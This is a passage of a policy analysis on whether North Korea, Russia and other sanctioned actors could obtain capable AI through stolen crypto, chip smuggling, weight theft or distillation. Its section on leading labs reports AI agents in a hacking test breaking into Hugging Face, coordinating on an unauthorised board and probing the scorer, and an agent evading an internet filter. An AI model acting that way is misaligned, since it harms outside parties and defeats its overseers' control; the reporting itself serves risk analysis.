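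The weakness of resilience is that someone has to do the work. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, could respond to Epoch's result by delivering its fixes sooner, but many operators of old industrial equipment cannot do the equivalent, and no software update protects people from a new virus. The resilience side has the better case on hacking, because capable models are already available and defenders can use the same tools. The case for restriction is stronger for biology skills that no published model yet has, because a few months' delay would do legitimate users little harm and a vaccine can take longer than that to develop.

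## The Binance theft: what stolen money could buy

A government that wants to train its own model instead of downloading one needs thousands of chips, and North Korea may now have the money for them. On 29 October 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest exchange, in what was probably the biggest such theft ever. The sum is around a sixth of North Korea's estimated yearly output, according to Howcroft's *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul*.

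The FBI blamed North Korea two days later. It named the TraderTraitor group, which it had also blamed for stealing about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit (FBI, 2025). The cryptocurrency-tracing companies TRM Labs and Chainalysis had reached the same conclusion within a day of the theft, according to Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026).

Kim Yo Jong, Kim Jong Un's sister, called the accusation "a trite provocation". President Trump also expressed doubt, telling reporters after the FBI's announcement, "We don't know if it's North Korea," according to Boston 25 News' *North Korea denies involvement in Binance hack and criticizes FBI probe*. The Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Трамп оспорил выводы ФБР о причастности КНДР к взлому криптобиржи Binance*, noted that the FBI had published the addresses of more than 600 cryptocurrency wallets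 but no proof of North Korean guilt, and that Trump was trying to improve relations with Kim Jong Un.

The FBI is probably right. The Justice Department repeated the accusation when it went to court over some of the money, and Trump had a diplomatic reason for doubt. But he declined to agree with investigators who had named a culprit within two days, which is bad for deterrence because attackers must expect punishment to be deterred.

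The theft roughly doubled what North Korea had stolen in the previous decade. TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* counts 100 incidents since 2017, with $7.4 billion stolen in 2026. The previous record was $2 billion, in 2025 (Gerut 2026, *North Korean operatives stole $2 billion last year*). By TRM's count, North Korea had stolen about $5.4 billion by the end of 2025, yet its published AI research still relied on a handful of old graphics cards. Either it preferred to spend the money on other things, such as missiles, or money was not the main obstacle.

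### How much the thieves can spend

Part of the haul was in stablecoins, tokens tied to the dollar. Their issuers can block individual tokens, and did so within hours. Tether alone froze more than $1.57 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Binance Rocked by $6.3B Crypto Heist as Hackers Drain Wallets*. Bitcoin and ether have no issuer, so nobody can freeze them in a private wallet. The frozen total later reached about $2.85 billion. The US Justice Department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) gives a figure of $2.9 billion, which also counts money seized or returned.

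Subtracting $2.85 billion from $6.3 billion leaves $3.45 billion, but that is a generous estimate of what the thieves can spend. The day after the theft, TRM valued the bitcoin and ether they held at about $2.4 billion. At the 18 November prices in The Rio Times' *Binance Wins US$6.5B Freeze in Abu Dhabi* (2026), the same coins would have been worth about $1.9 billion. On 20 November, Elliptic, another tracing company, found about $2.35 billion in wallets linked to the theft, according to UA.News' *Elliptic detects $247 mln movement after Binance hack*. The thieves may control more, because some coins had moved to wallets that are harder to identify.

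They also have to turn the coins into money that a chip dealer will accept. The Block's *Elliptic says Binance hackers swapped stolen tokens for $124M in bitcoin* (2026) reported that in early November Elliptic thought they had cashed out only a "negligible amount". Two weeks later, Elliptic still saw little evidence of cashing out. Ari Redbord of TRM told Reuters that laundering the haul could take months or even years, but that even a small fraction would make the theft worthwhile.

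### About 33,000 chips, on paper

Colossus, the AI cluster that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, gives a guide to prices. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, by Konstantin Pilz, James Sanders, Robi Rahman and colleagues (2025), reports that in March 2025 it had 200,000 AI chips and about $7 billion of hardware, and needed 300 megawatts of power. That is about $35,000 and 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including each chip's share of the other equipment.

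If North Korea had to pay triple, each chip would cost it $105,000. Its $3.45 billion would buy about 33,000 chips, which would need about 50 megawatts. The amount of training they could do in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, is

chips × speed × utilisation × time = 33,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10<sup>6</sup>) ≈ 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP

Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that goes into useful work. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train GPT-4, released in 2023, and that xAI used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> for Grok 4, released in 2025. North Korea's hypothetical cluster could perform about five times the training computation used for GPT-4, about a fifth of that used for Grok 4, and nineteen times that used for Kimi K2.5. With current methods, that could produce a very capable model, though probably not a leading one.

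The result depends on these assumptions:

- North Korea can spend all $3.45 billion, and spends it only on computing hardware. The Colossus figure leaves out the building, which at a typical American cost of about $10 million a megawatt would add half a billion dollars. Soldiers do much of North Korea's construction, so it might pay less.
- Dealers will sell it as many chips as it can pay for, at three times the normal price.
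- Each chip is as fast as Nvidia's H100, at about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second.
- Its engineers reach 40 percent utilisation. Meta, which has some of the world's most experienced engineers, reported 38 to 43 percent for its Llama 3 model in 2024.
- The whole cluster works on one successful training run for 100 days. Real developers also run a great many experiments, and Epoch found that these took more of OpenAI's computing in 2024 than its final training runs did.

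The weakest assumption is that North Korea could find sellers for that many chips. The amount of usable money and the price are also very uncertain. The table changes one assumption at a time:

| Change from the basic estimate | Chips | Power | FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33,000 | 50 MW | 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| $2.35 billion to spend | 22,000 | 34 MW | 7.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
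| Half of that, after laundering and other losses | 11,000 | 17 MW | 3.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Chips at 1.5 times the normal price | 66,000 | 99 MW | 2.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 20 percent utilisation | 33,000 | 50 MW | 5.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Sellers supply only 1,000 chips | 1,000 | 1.5 MW | 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> |

A third of the money would still pay for more training than GPT-4 received. Limiting the supply to 1,000 chips would make far more difference and would leave most of the money unspent. With engineers as good as Moonshot's, 1,000 chips could still match the training of Kimi K2.5 in about five and a half months. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained V3, one of the best open-weight models of 2024, on 2,048 chips in about two months. At triple the normal price, that many chips would cost $215 million, or about a thirtieth of what the hackers took.

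### Chip smuggling and export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. The rule also covers chips made abroad with American technology, including Nvidia's. North Korea is under a much older and nearly complete embargo. The chip controls have slowed but not stopped the flow of chips into China. In a 2025 study for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

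North Korea's 33,000 chips would be nearly a quarter of that middle estimate, but more than three times the low one. Court cases are a better guide to what a single network can handle. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. North Korea's order would be worth about $1.15 billion at normal prices, so it would need about seven such networks, or a much larger one.

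Chinese buyers seem to pay much less than triple. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that dealers in China were selling servers with Nvidia's banned B200 chips at about 50 percent above the American price. It estimated that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's chips had entered China in three months. A North Korean buyer would have to outbid Chinese companies and pay someone to take the goods across another border.

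China's attitude could matter more than the price. Its government has reason to tolerate smuggling that brings scarce chips into the country, but not smuggling that sends them on to North Korea, whose weapons programmes cause it trouble. The order would also be hard to hide. Chips like these usually come eight to a server, so North Korea would need about 4,100 servers, weighing more than 500 tonnes. A cargo ship could easily carry them, but customs officers, dealers and rival buyers would all have had a chance to notice the order first.

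Limited chip supply has held back much better-placed developers. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the American ban on advanced chips and had never been money. He had a legal company, Chinese suppliers and a stock of chips bought before the ban.

### Power, people and secrecy

South Korea's statistics agency estimates that North Korea has generated around 25 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity a year in recent years, an average of about 2,850 megawatts. A 50-megawatt cluster would use less than 2 percent of that, which the government could supply by cutting off other users. Keeping the supply steady would be a bigger problem, because hydroelectric dams generate more than half of the country's electricity and their output falls in the dry, frozen winter.

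A power cut does not have to ruin a training run, because engineers save the model's weights at intervals and can restart from the last copy, but frequent cuts would waste time and damage equipment. Diesel generators could replace the grid, but at about a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour they would burn 300,000 litres a day. Over 100 days they would use about 190,000 barrels, more than a third of the 500,000 barrels of refined fuel that the United Nations allows North Korea to import each year. The country ignores that limit, but its army and farmers already want the fuel. A site beside a hydroelectric dam would be more sensible.

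North Koreans have also had no known chance to practise running a cluster. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100 chips. Over 54 days, its engineers had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, and faulty hardware caused most of them. With twice as many chips, there would be an interruption about every hour and a half. North Korea's mathematicians and programmers could learn to handle this, but they would have no support from the manufacturer and would have to smuggle in every replacement part. A smaller cluster would be much easier to keep running.

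Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat. Fifty megawatts of heat is about twice what the Yongbyon reactor gives off at full power, and analysts have monitored that reactor's cooling water by satellite for decades. Engineers could put the computers inside a mountain and release the heat into a river, but they would still need new power lines and large pumps. Investigators could also follow the money, since bitcoin transactions are public and several companies are tracking the stolen coins. A cluster of 1,000 chips, however, would draw no more power than a modest factory, and outsiders could easily miss it, as they missed North Korea's centrifuge hall.

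Discovery might not stop the project, just as it did not stop Yongbyon. But chips are more vulnerable than plutonium in one respect, because they break and go out of date, so the owner must keep buying replacements.

North Korea could get more from the money by using it to run other people's models. At triple the open-market price, an eight-chip server that can run Kimi K3 would cost about $1.5 million. A hundred of them would cost $150 million, draw 1.5 megawatts and handle roughly 5,000 conversations at once, assuming about 50 per server. That would suit North Korea's hackers very well, but they would need 800 modern chips, many more than public evidence shows the country has.

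### Renting for a few months

Renting chips would be far cheaper than buying them. The basic estimate is 33,000 chips running for 2,400 hours each, or about 79 million chip-hours, which would cost about $200 million at $2.50 an hour. A run the size of Kimi K2.5's would cost about $10 million. Very few companies could rent out 33,000 chips at once, and they would want to know a great deal about the customer. A front company that rented 2,000 chips for three months would look more like an ordinary start-up. The main safeguard is the cloud company's check on who is paying. The customer would also have to keep its data and half-trained model on the cloud company's computers, where the company could find them and close the account.

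### Stealing a model's weights

North Korea's hackers might prefer to steal a finished model, since theft is their specialty. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav, Ajay Karpur and colleagues at the American research institute RAND, is the standard assessment of that risk. It sorts attackers into five levels by skill and resources. A fourth-level operation is comparable to 100 skilled people working for a year with up to $10 million, and a fifth-level operation to 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion. The study describes the security a developer would need against each level, and concludes that no developer could yet keep out fifth-level attackers. Developing that level of security would, according to the study, take years of work and the help of government security agencies.

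North Korea probably belongs near the fourth level. It has thousands of hackers, and $10 million is less than half a percent of the $2.35 billion that Elliptic could see in November. It is still not equal to the American or Chinese intelligence services, which have spent decades building access to other people's networks. But the Binance theft suggests that its best group can defeat a rich company with strong reasons to protect itself.

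AI developers have improved their security since the RAND study, but it may not be enough to stop North Korea. When Anthropic introduced stricter protection with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it aimed to stop criminal gangs, terrorists and most company insiders. Its policy explicitly excluded state programmes that single out the company for attack, which would include a North Korean operation to steal Claude.

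In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers. He had copied the files over roughly a year before Google noticed. In early 2024 an employee at one of the French company Mistral's customers leaked the weights of an older Mistral model. No developer seems to have announced the theft of a leading closed model's weights. That is somewhat reassuring, but a developer might not notice a theft, or might not announce one it found.

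A stolen model would give North Korea a brief advantage. The thieves would get one version, with no later improvements, and would need servers like those that run Kimi. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by three to seven months, so within about that time North Korea could download something comparable for free. Theft is mainly worth the trouble, and would do the most harm, if North Korea wants skills that developers deliberately keep out of their published models, such as advanced hacking or perhaps virology, or if it needs to attack before defenders have had those months to prepare.

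### Distillation at second hand

Developers complained in early 2026 that others were copying their models through distillation. OpenAI told a congressional committee in February that DeepSeek was still training on the outputs of American models. The same month, Google reported a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to reproduce Gemini's reasoning. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

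These companies compete with the ones they accuse, and Anthropic has long campaigned for tighter controls on chip exports, so it had an interest in making the copying look important. Its numbers are still useful for judging scale. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is about 670 each, which is not much for a busy programmer. If the average answer were 1,000 tokens long, the answers would total 16 billion tokens. At $25 per million tokens, a typical price for a top model at the time, they would cost $400,000.

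Training on the collection would also be cheap. A model with 27 billion weights would take 6 × (27 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (16 × 10<sup>9</sup>), or about 2.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. Sixteen A800 chips, the number the satellite company Chang Guang used, could do that in about two weeks at 40 percent utilisation. Distillation is within North Korea's reach, unlike a 33,000-chip cluster, because the country already has people practised at working under false names.

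North Korea would gain less from distillation than the low cost suggests. Distillation works best on a model that is already good, so North Korea would have to start from a downloaded one, and a small model cannot absorb everything a large one knows. The copy would improve mainly at the kinds of tasks the questions covered. Claude would also refuse many of the most dangerous questions, leaving few answers about weapons to learn from. A campaign big enough to matter would also create a pattern the developer can look for, which is how Anthropic says it found all three companies.

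North Korea can also rely on copying done by others. Anthropic attributes more than 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot, which publishes the weights of its Kimi models. If Anthropic is right, anyone who downloads a recent Kimi model may get some of the capabilities Moonshot copied from Claude, without opening an account or spending any of the stolen money.

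## Which actors are likely to get there, and when

North Korea would find it much easier to download or copy a capable model than to train one, and so would every other marginalised actor. These actors differ more in what they want and in what holds them back:

| Actor | Aims | Route | Level of AI reached | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China under Mao, to 1964 | Security against nuclear threats, prestige | Built its own bomb after early Soviet help | None (an atomic bomb) | Poverty, the break with Moscow |
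| Aum Shinrikyo, 1990 to 1995 | To hasten the end of the world | Bought equipment and made its own weapons | None (nerve gas) | Too little hands-on skill, bad leadership |
| North Korea | Survival of the Kim family's rule, money | Downloads, accounts under false names, smuggled chips | Makes task-specific AI, uses foreign general-purpose models | Chips |
| Iran | Survival of the regime, regional influence | The same, with some Russian and Chinese help | Makes task-specific AI, uses foreign general-purpose models | Chips, war damage, its own internet blackouts |
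| The Houthis | Control of Yemen, war on Israel and its allies | Accounts with AI companies, Iranian help | Probably used a leading hosted model until the ban | Engineers, parts for weapons |
| Russia | Victory in Ukraine, great-power standing | Its own models, Chinese open models, smuggled chips | Uses task-specific AI in war, makes general models that trail the leaders | Chips in large numbers |

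Aum is the only actor in the table that wanted a catastrophe for its own sake, and the only one that never governed a territory. The others rule populations, and their enemies know where to attack them. They could still cause a disaster by accident or in desperation, but the actors with the best access to AI don't have the most extreme aims. This is less reassuring when model weights are published, because a group like Aum can download the same weights as a government.

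### Russia, a great power short of chips

Russia is only partly marginalised, although Eric Schmidt listed it with North Korea and Iran. It trades heavily with China and India, has a permanent seat on the United Nations Security Council and produces its own language models. But since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, sanctions have cut it off from the chips it most needs.

Sber, a state-controlled bank, leads Russia's AI work with a model called GigaChat. bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* describes tests in which the newspaper Novaya Gazeta found that the models of two other big Russian companies build on Alibaba's Qwen. Sber's developers admitted that DeepSeek's V3 had "inspired" GigaChat, which failed some fairly basic tasks. Novaya Gazeta is critical of the Kremlin, but BFM.ru's *«Сбер» и «Яндекс» признали отставание российской ИИ-отрасли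 от Китая и США* (2026) reports that Sber and the technology company Yandex themselves acknowledged in September that Russian AI is behind China and the US.

Russia's imports of AI chips in 2024 were 84 percent below their pre-war level, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis that To Vima republished. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, cautions that the figure misses some shipments through third countries. An unnamed expert with inside knowledge of the Russian bank Sber told the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL (2025) that it had acquired about 9,000 graphics chips since the invasion of Ukraine. Russian buyers can find chips through China or Central Asia, but one specialist told the Journal that "the crucial problem is buying them at scale".

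Money seems less of a problem. Outside experts put the cost of developing Sber's largest model at 4 to 6 billion roubles (roughly $50 million to $70 million), according to Vedomosti's *«Сбер» представит крупнейшую российскую языковую модель в конце ноября* (2026). That is about 2 percent of what the Binance thieves might be able to spend.

China has not made up for Russia's shortage of AI chips. During Vladimir Putin's visit to Beijing in May, Sber's chief executive, German Gref, said he hoped to use Chinese chips, according to Reuters' *Sberbank seeks Chinese chips to power Russia’s GigaChat AI model* (2026). A person with knowledge of the talks later called them inconclusive. Sber would have to compete for the chips with Chinese internet companies. ByteDance alone has ordered $5.6 billion of one Huawei chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat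 AI*. The same article says that Russia's most advanced chipmaker hopes by 2030 to reach a manufacturing process about 25 years behind the best.

In *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, Kiselev (2026) puts more of the blame on Russia's institutions. He thinks technology stagnates in countries where a small circle holds all the power, because innovators cannot defend their property. He also cites Iran, where a boom in technology companies ended when members of the elite seized them. His theory may explain why Russia has no equivalent of OpenAI, but it can't be a general law, because China's AI companies have done well under one-party rule.

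Russia has done much better with weapons. Sokolov's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* describes an army applying simple automation on an industrial scale with smuggled components. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* examined 705 AI-related components and found that American firms accounted for about 57 percent of the processors, while China supplied less than 9 percent of all parts. Export controls have therefore hindered Russia's large models far more than its drones, which need only a few small chips each.

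Russia can pass on what it learns about drones. It reportedly sent Iran drone hardware during the 2026 war, and it has supplied North Korea with electronic warfare equipment. Kempkey and colleagues say that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already have a working network for exchanging knowledge, but the exchanges with public evidence mostly concern weapons and tactics. Russia has few chips to spare for anyone else's large models.

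Russia may instead rent computing power abroad. After Ukrainian drones attacked Russian data centres, Putin signed a decree that lets companies use foreign ones with the security services' permission, as Bryanski reports in *Kazakhstan boosts AI cooperation with Russia*. Sber and Yandex have not said whether they will do so. Kazakhstan is an obvious candidate, because it welcomes Russian companies and can still buy American chips. Freedom Holding, a Kazakh bank, plans to buy up to 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. At eight chips per server, that would be up to 2,400 chips, more than DeepSeek used to train V3. But the bank's founder has renounced his Russian citizenship and cut his business ties with Russia, and there is no sign that Russian developers will get access to these servers.

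### Who has the computing power

The best reason to expect marginalised states not to lead is that almost all the chips are elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* used customs records to estimate in October 2026 that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries, including Germany, Japan and the Gulf states, share the remaining 18 percent or so. Epoch AI's May 2025 estimate of China's share was 15 percent, but it measured the performance of large clusters, so the two figures do not show a decline.

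Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's total AI computing power at the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. The 33,000 chips that North Korea might buy with the Binance money would be 0.2 percent of that. The four Titan XP cards in the North Korean research paper together have about a twentieth of the computing power of one H100.

The leaders are also still buying chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If the world's stock grows at that rate, and a country buys 33,000 chips and then stops, its share of the stock would fall from 0.2 percent to 0.03 percent in two years.

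China has few AI chips to give its sanctioned partners. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this figure could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. Epoch AI thinks Huawei would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's output even if it smuggled in ten times as much usable high-speed memory as China will make for it in 2028.

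Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all China's AI compute. It estimated the range in two ways, from allegations about how chips left legal supply chains and from the volumes that dealers in China were reselling, and the two results overlap substantially. North Korea's hypothetical order would be 5 percent of the median, so it looks less far-fetched than it did under the older, lower smuggling estimates.

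A chip's location also does not show who uses it. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Several of them rent it to customers around the world, some of whom may be using false names.

### Why a trailing actor can still do harm

An actor that wants to attack a waterworks does not need the world's best model if last year's is good enough. Asya Bergal, writing for the research group AI Impacts, described a version of this danger that does not require malice. Large organisations make most of the progress, but they are bad at keeping their software secret, and smaller teams soon reproduce their work with far fewer resources. If artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, is much easier to build than to make safe, many teams might build an unsafe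 version before anyone builds a safe one. Even if a safe version comes first, it might not be able to protect people from the unsafe ones that follow.

Her description of small teams fits the recent record of open-weight models fairly well, but most of the actors in the table are not small teams close behind the leaders. They rely on companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba to reproduce the leaders' work, so decisions in Beijing and Hangzhou have more influence on what they get than their own research does.

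The political scientist James Fearon supports part of this concern in his paper for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research institute RAND. He doubts that AGI would let one state destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a single strike, since the rival could use decoys, move its weapons and keep its systems off the internet. He worries more that AGI would help individuals and small groups make biological, chemical and radiological weapons.

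His doubts about a disarming strike are somewhat reassuring about North Korea. If even a large lead in AI cannot remove a nuclear deterrent, Kim Jong Un has less reason to gamble on catching up. But North Korea's arsenal is small and its warning systems are poor, so the country may not count as well prepared. Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that leaders' beliefs about AI can matter more than its actual capabilities.

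How dangerous a model is also depends on where someone uses it. Qi Haotian, a Chinese contributor to an American-Chinese collection of essays, argues that tools for designing organisms become most dangerous where laboratories are poorly supervised and materials cross borders easily. An isolated state can decide for itself how closely to supervise its laboratories, but its isolation makes the materials harder to get.

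### Turning a gap in compute into a date

An actor that insists on training its own model has to wait until better methods make the training affordable. If the compute needed for a fixed ability falls by a factor of *g* each year, a run that now takes C<sub>target</sub> will take C<sub>target</sub> / g<sup>t</sup> after *t* years. The actor can afford it once that figure has fallen to C<sub>actor</sub>, the most training compute it can manage. Solving for *t* gives

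t = ln(C<sub>target</sub> / C<sub>actor</sub>) / ln(g)

The target, the 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP that trained Grok 4, is about 4.5 times the budget of an actor with the hypothetical Binance cluster, which is 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. With *g* = 3, the actor would wait 1.51 / 1.10, or about 1.4 years. With *g* = 6, the wait would be about 0.8 years.

The wait starts from the date of the training methods that the target figure assumes. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so a wait of 1.4 years ends around the end of November 2026. On these assumptions, anyone who already had the cluster could now train a model as good as Grok 4. An ability that takes 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP with the methods of December 2026 would come within reach around April 2028 if *g* is 3, or October 2027 if it is 6.

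The same target gives very different waits for other hardware:

| Hardware and time in use | FLOP | Wait if *g* = 3 | Wait if *g* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea's four Titan XPs, one year | 1.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 11.5 years | 7.1 years |
| Iran's Simorgh, one year | 1.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 9.3 years | 5.7 years |
| 1,000 modern chips, 100 days | 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 4.5 years | 2.8 years |
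| Sber's reported 9,000 chips, 100 days | 1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3.6 years | 2.2 years |
| 33,000 modern chips, 100 days | 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 1.4 years | 0.8 years |

The figures for the Titan XPs and Simorgh are generous, because they are based on the hardware running at full rated speed all year. Nobody has published which chips Sber owns, so its figure is based on an assumed speed of a third of an H100's and 40 percent utilisation.

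Because the formula is logarithmic, large differences in hardware make fairly small differences in time. Taking away nine tenths of an actor's chips delays it by 2.1 years if *g* is 3, and by 1.3 years if *g* is 6. Both are well short of the four or five years that Robert Johnson thought a successful attack on China's nuclear sites might gain. An analyst who misjudges a secret cluster's size by a factor of two will be wrong about the date by less than eight months.

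The dates are probably too early because they assume that new methods reach the actor at once, although leading companies keep some of theirs secret, and that the actor already has the chips. The actor can smuggle chips while it waits, so whichever takes longer sets the date. If North Korea needed four years to collect 33,000 chips, the 1.4 years would not affect the date. The training run and any failed attempts would add more time.

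The formula also estimates when an actor will reach a fixed level of ability, but the leaders will keep advancing in the meantime. If their largest training runs grow 2.5 times a year, the same rate as chip sales, those runs will use about 1.8 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP after 1.4 years. The buyer with 33,000 chips would reach the fixed level by then, but the leaders would be using 16 times as much compute as it could, up from 4.5 times at the start.

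Someone who downloads a model avoids these waits. If open-weight models continue to trail the frontier by three to seven months, an ability that first appears in December 2026 should be available to download between March and July 2027. This depends mainly on at least one developer near the frontier continuing to publish its models without removing that ability.

No one seems to have published a forecast of when North Korea, Iran, the Houthis or a terrorist group will have a model of a given ability. Kempkey and colleagues, who come closest to the subject, decline to make one. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who also wrote for the RAND collection, forecasts that by 2027 the best AI will be able to do most economically valuable work done on a computer and will greatly lower the barriers to cyber warfare and biological weapons. Adding the recent open-weight lag to his date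 suggests that anyone could get such a model by the middle of 2028, but only if he is right and the lag does not change. Neither his forecast nor the formula covers what actors will want to do with the model, and the nuclear forecasters made their most consistent mistakes about intentions.

### The leaders as the reckless actors

Brundage thinks the more immediate danger comes from the companies and countries leading in AI. He argues that rivalry already pushes them to cut corners on safety and security, and that the consequences will get worse as AI improves. On this view, the most likely reckless actor is a company in California or Beijing, or the government behind it. Such an actor gets dangerous systems first and runs far more copies of them than an isolated state could.

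An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 is the best evidence for this view. The company was testing how well its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, could hack. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had no part in the test. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

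Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company discovered only on 20 July that its agents had probably done it. One of the world's richest AI developers took a week after the attack ended to trace it to its own test, and a poorer developer with less monitoring might never have done so.

OpenAI then slowed down briefly. On 18 August it said it had put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 3 September it began releasing GPT-6 Astra. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models where tools were involved. The Associated Press linked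 this pause instead to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests it did not reliably stay within the limits of its tasks. Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations in badly configured tests, said at the end of August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

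These events show that the leaders do not fully control their agents. They are weaker evidence that the leaders are reckless, since a break-in at a software company is not a catastrophe. The pauses also count against the simplest version of Brundage's argument, because OpenAI gave up a planned release in a very competitive market. But its first pause did not prevent another escape a few weeks later.

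Outsiders know about the July attack because the victim, the developer and independent investigators all published accounts. An equivalent accident in Pyongyang would probably stay secret, so a count of known incidents will exaggerate leading developers' share of accidents. The three quantities in the risk formula give a clearer comparison. Leading developers use powerful systems much more often than marginalised states do, and their stronger systems could do more damage if they failed. Each use may be more likely to go wrong in a marginalised state, but the differences in frequency and damage are currently so large that an accident at a leading developer seems the greater danger.

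Sarah Kreps, who wrote the opening paper in the RAND collection, disagrees with Brundage about speed. She thinks the riskiest time is a long period in which states cannot tell how close their rivals are to AGI, so a faster and more open race might be safer. The July attack fits Brundage's argument better, because OpenAI's problem was its own agents, not uncertainty about a rival.

The two dangers can also make each other worse. Kempkey and colleagues suggest that wars among smaller states could push armies to deploy AI before it is reliable, though they regard this as the most speculative part of their study. If leaders fear that marginalised states are catching up, they have another excuse to hurry.

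### Fanatical rulers in a leading state

A fanatical leadership could also come to power in a state that already has the best AI. Germany was a world leader in physics and chemistry when the Nazis took power in 1933. They drove out many of its best scientists, some of whom helped build the American atomic bomb. A similar regime that inherited finished AI models and data centres would lose less by driving out its scientists, because the models would keep working.

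Fanatics who take over a state that already has a leading model skip the stage at which most marginalised actors fail, which is obtaining one. Suppose that over ten years a marginalised state has a one-in-five chance of coming under fanatical rulers, who then have a one-in-fifty chance of obtaining a leading model. The combined risk is 0.4 percent. If a leading state has a one-in-fifty chance of falling to such rulers, its risk is 2 percent, five times as high. But if a catastrophe requires only a dangerous model that anyone can download, the marginalised state's risk rises to close to 20 percent, while the leading state's stays at 2 percent. Which kind of state deserves more attention therefore depends on how advanced an AI model must be to cause a catastrophe.

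Barnett and Scher include this danger under "lock-in", the risk that harmful values or rulers become permanent, as under a stable global dictatorship. In one of the four futures they assess, the United States government races to build advanced AI and takes control of its development worldwide. They think this would limit misuse by others, but they rate the risks of war, loss of control and lock-in as high. The policy that best keeps AI away from isolated states could therefore put it under the control of a government that nobody could restrain.

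Elections, courts and a free press make a fanatical takeover less likely in some leading states than in others. But those institutions depend on officials and soldiers who can refuse orders, and AI could replace many of these people. Export controls and sanctions, the usual tools against marginalised states, would be useless against a state that controls most of the chips.

### Whether the leaders could hold others back

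The United States and China together have about 82 percent of the AI compute installed since 2022 and nearly all the best models. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the leading AI chips, according to Stanford HAI. If the US and Chinese governments agreed to do so, they could make it very hard for anyone else to train a large model.

The United States and China have a clear common interest in keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and criminals, who could attack either country. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Chan proposes that they agree on what models should refuse to do, share information about people who try to misuse them, and set up a crisis hotline. Common rules would stop what he calls "safety arbitrage", in which an attacker looks for the least restrictive model in either country. A hotline could help if a group made its attack look as if it came from Washington or Beijing.

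The United States and China have made slow progress. Their first official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, produced nothing substantial. Later that year they agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that after a summit on 25 September 2026, Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and what it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. Beijing called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. The incident channel resembles Chan's hotline, but neither government has announced any limits on models.

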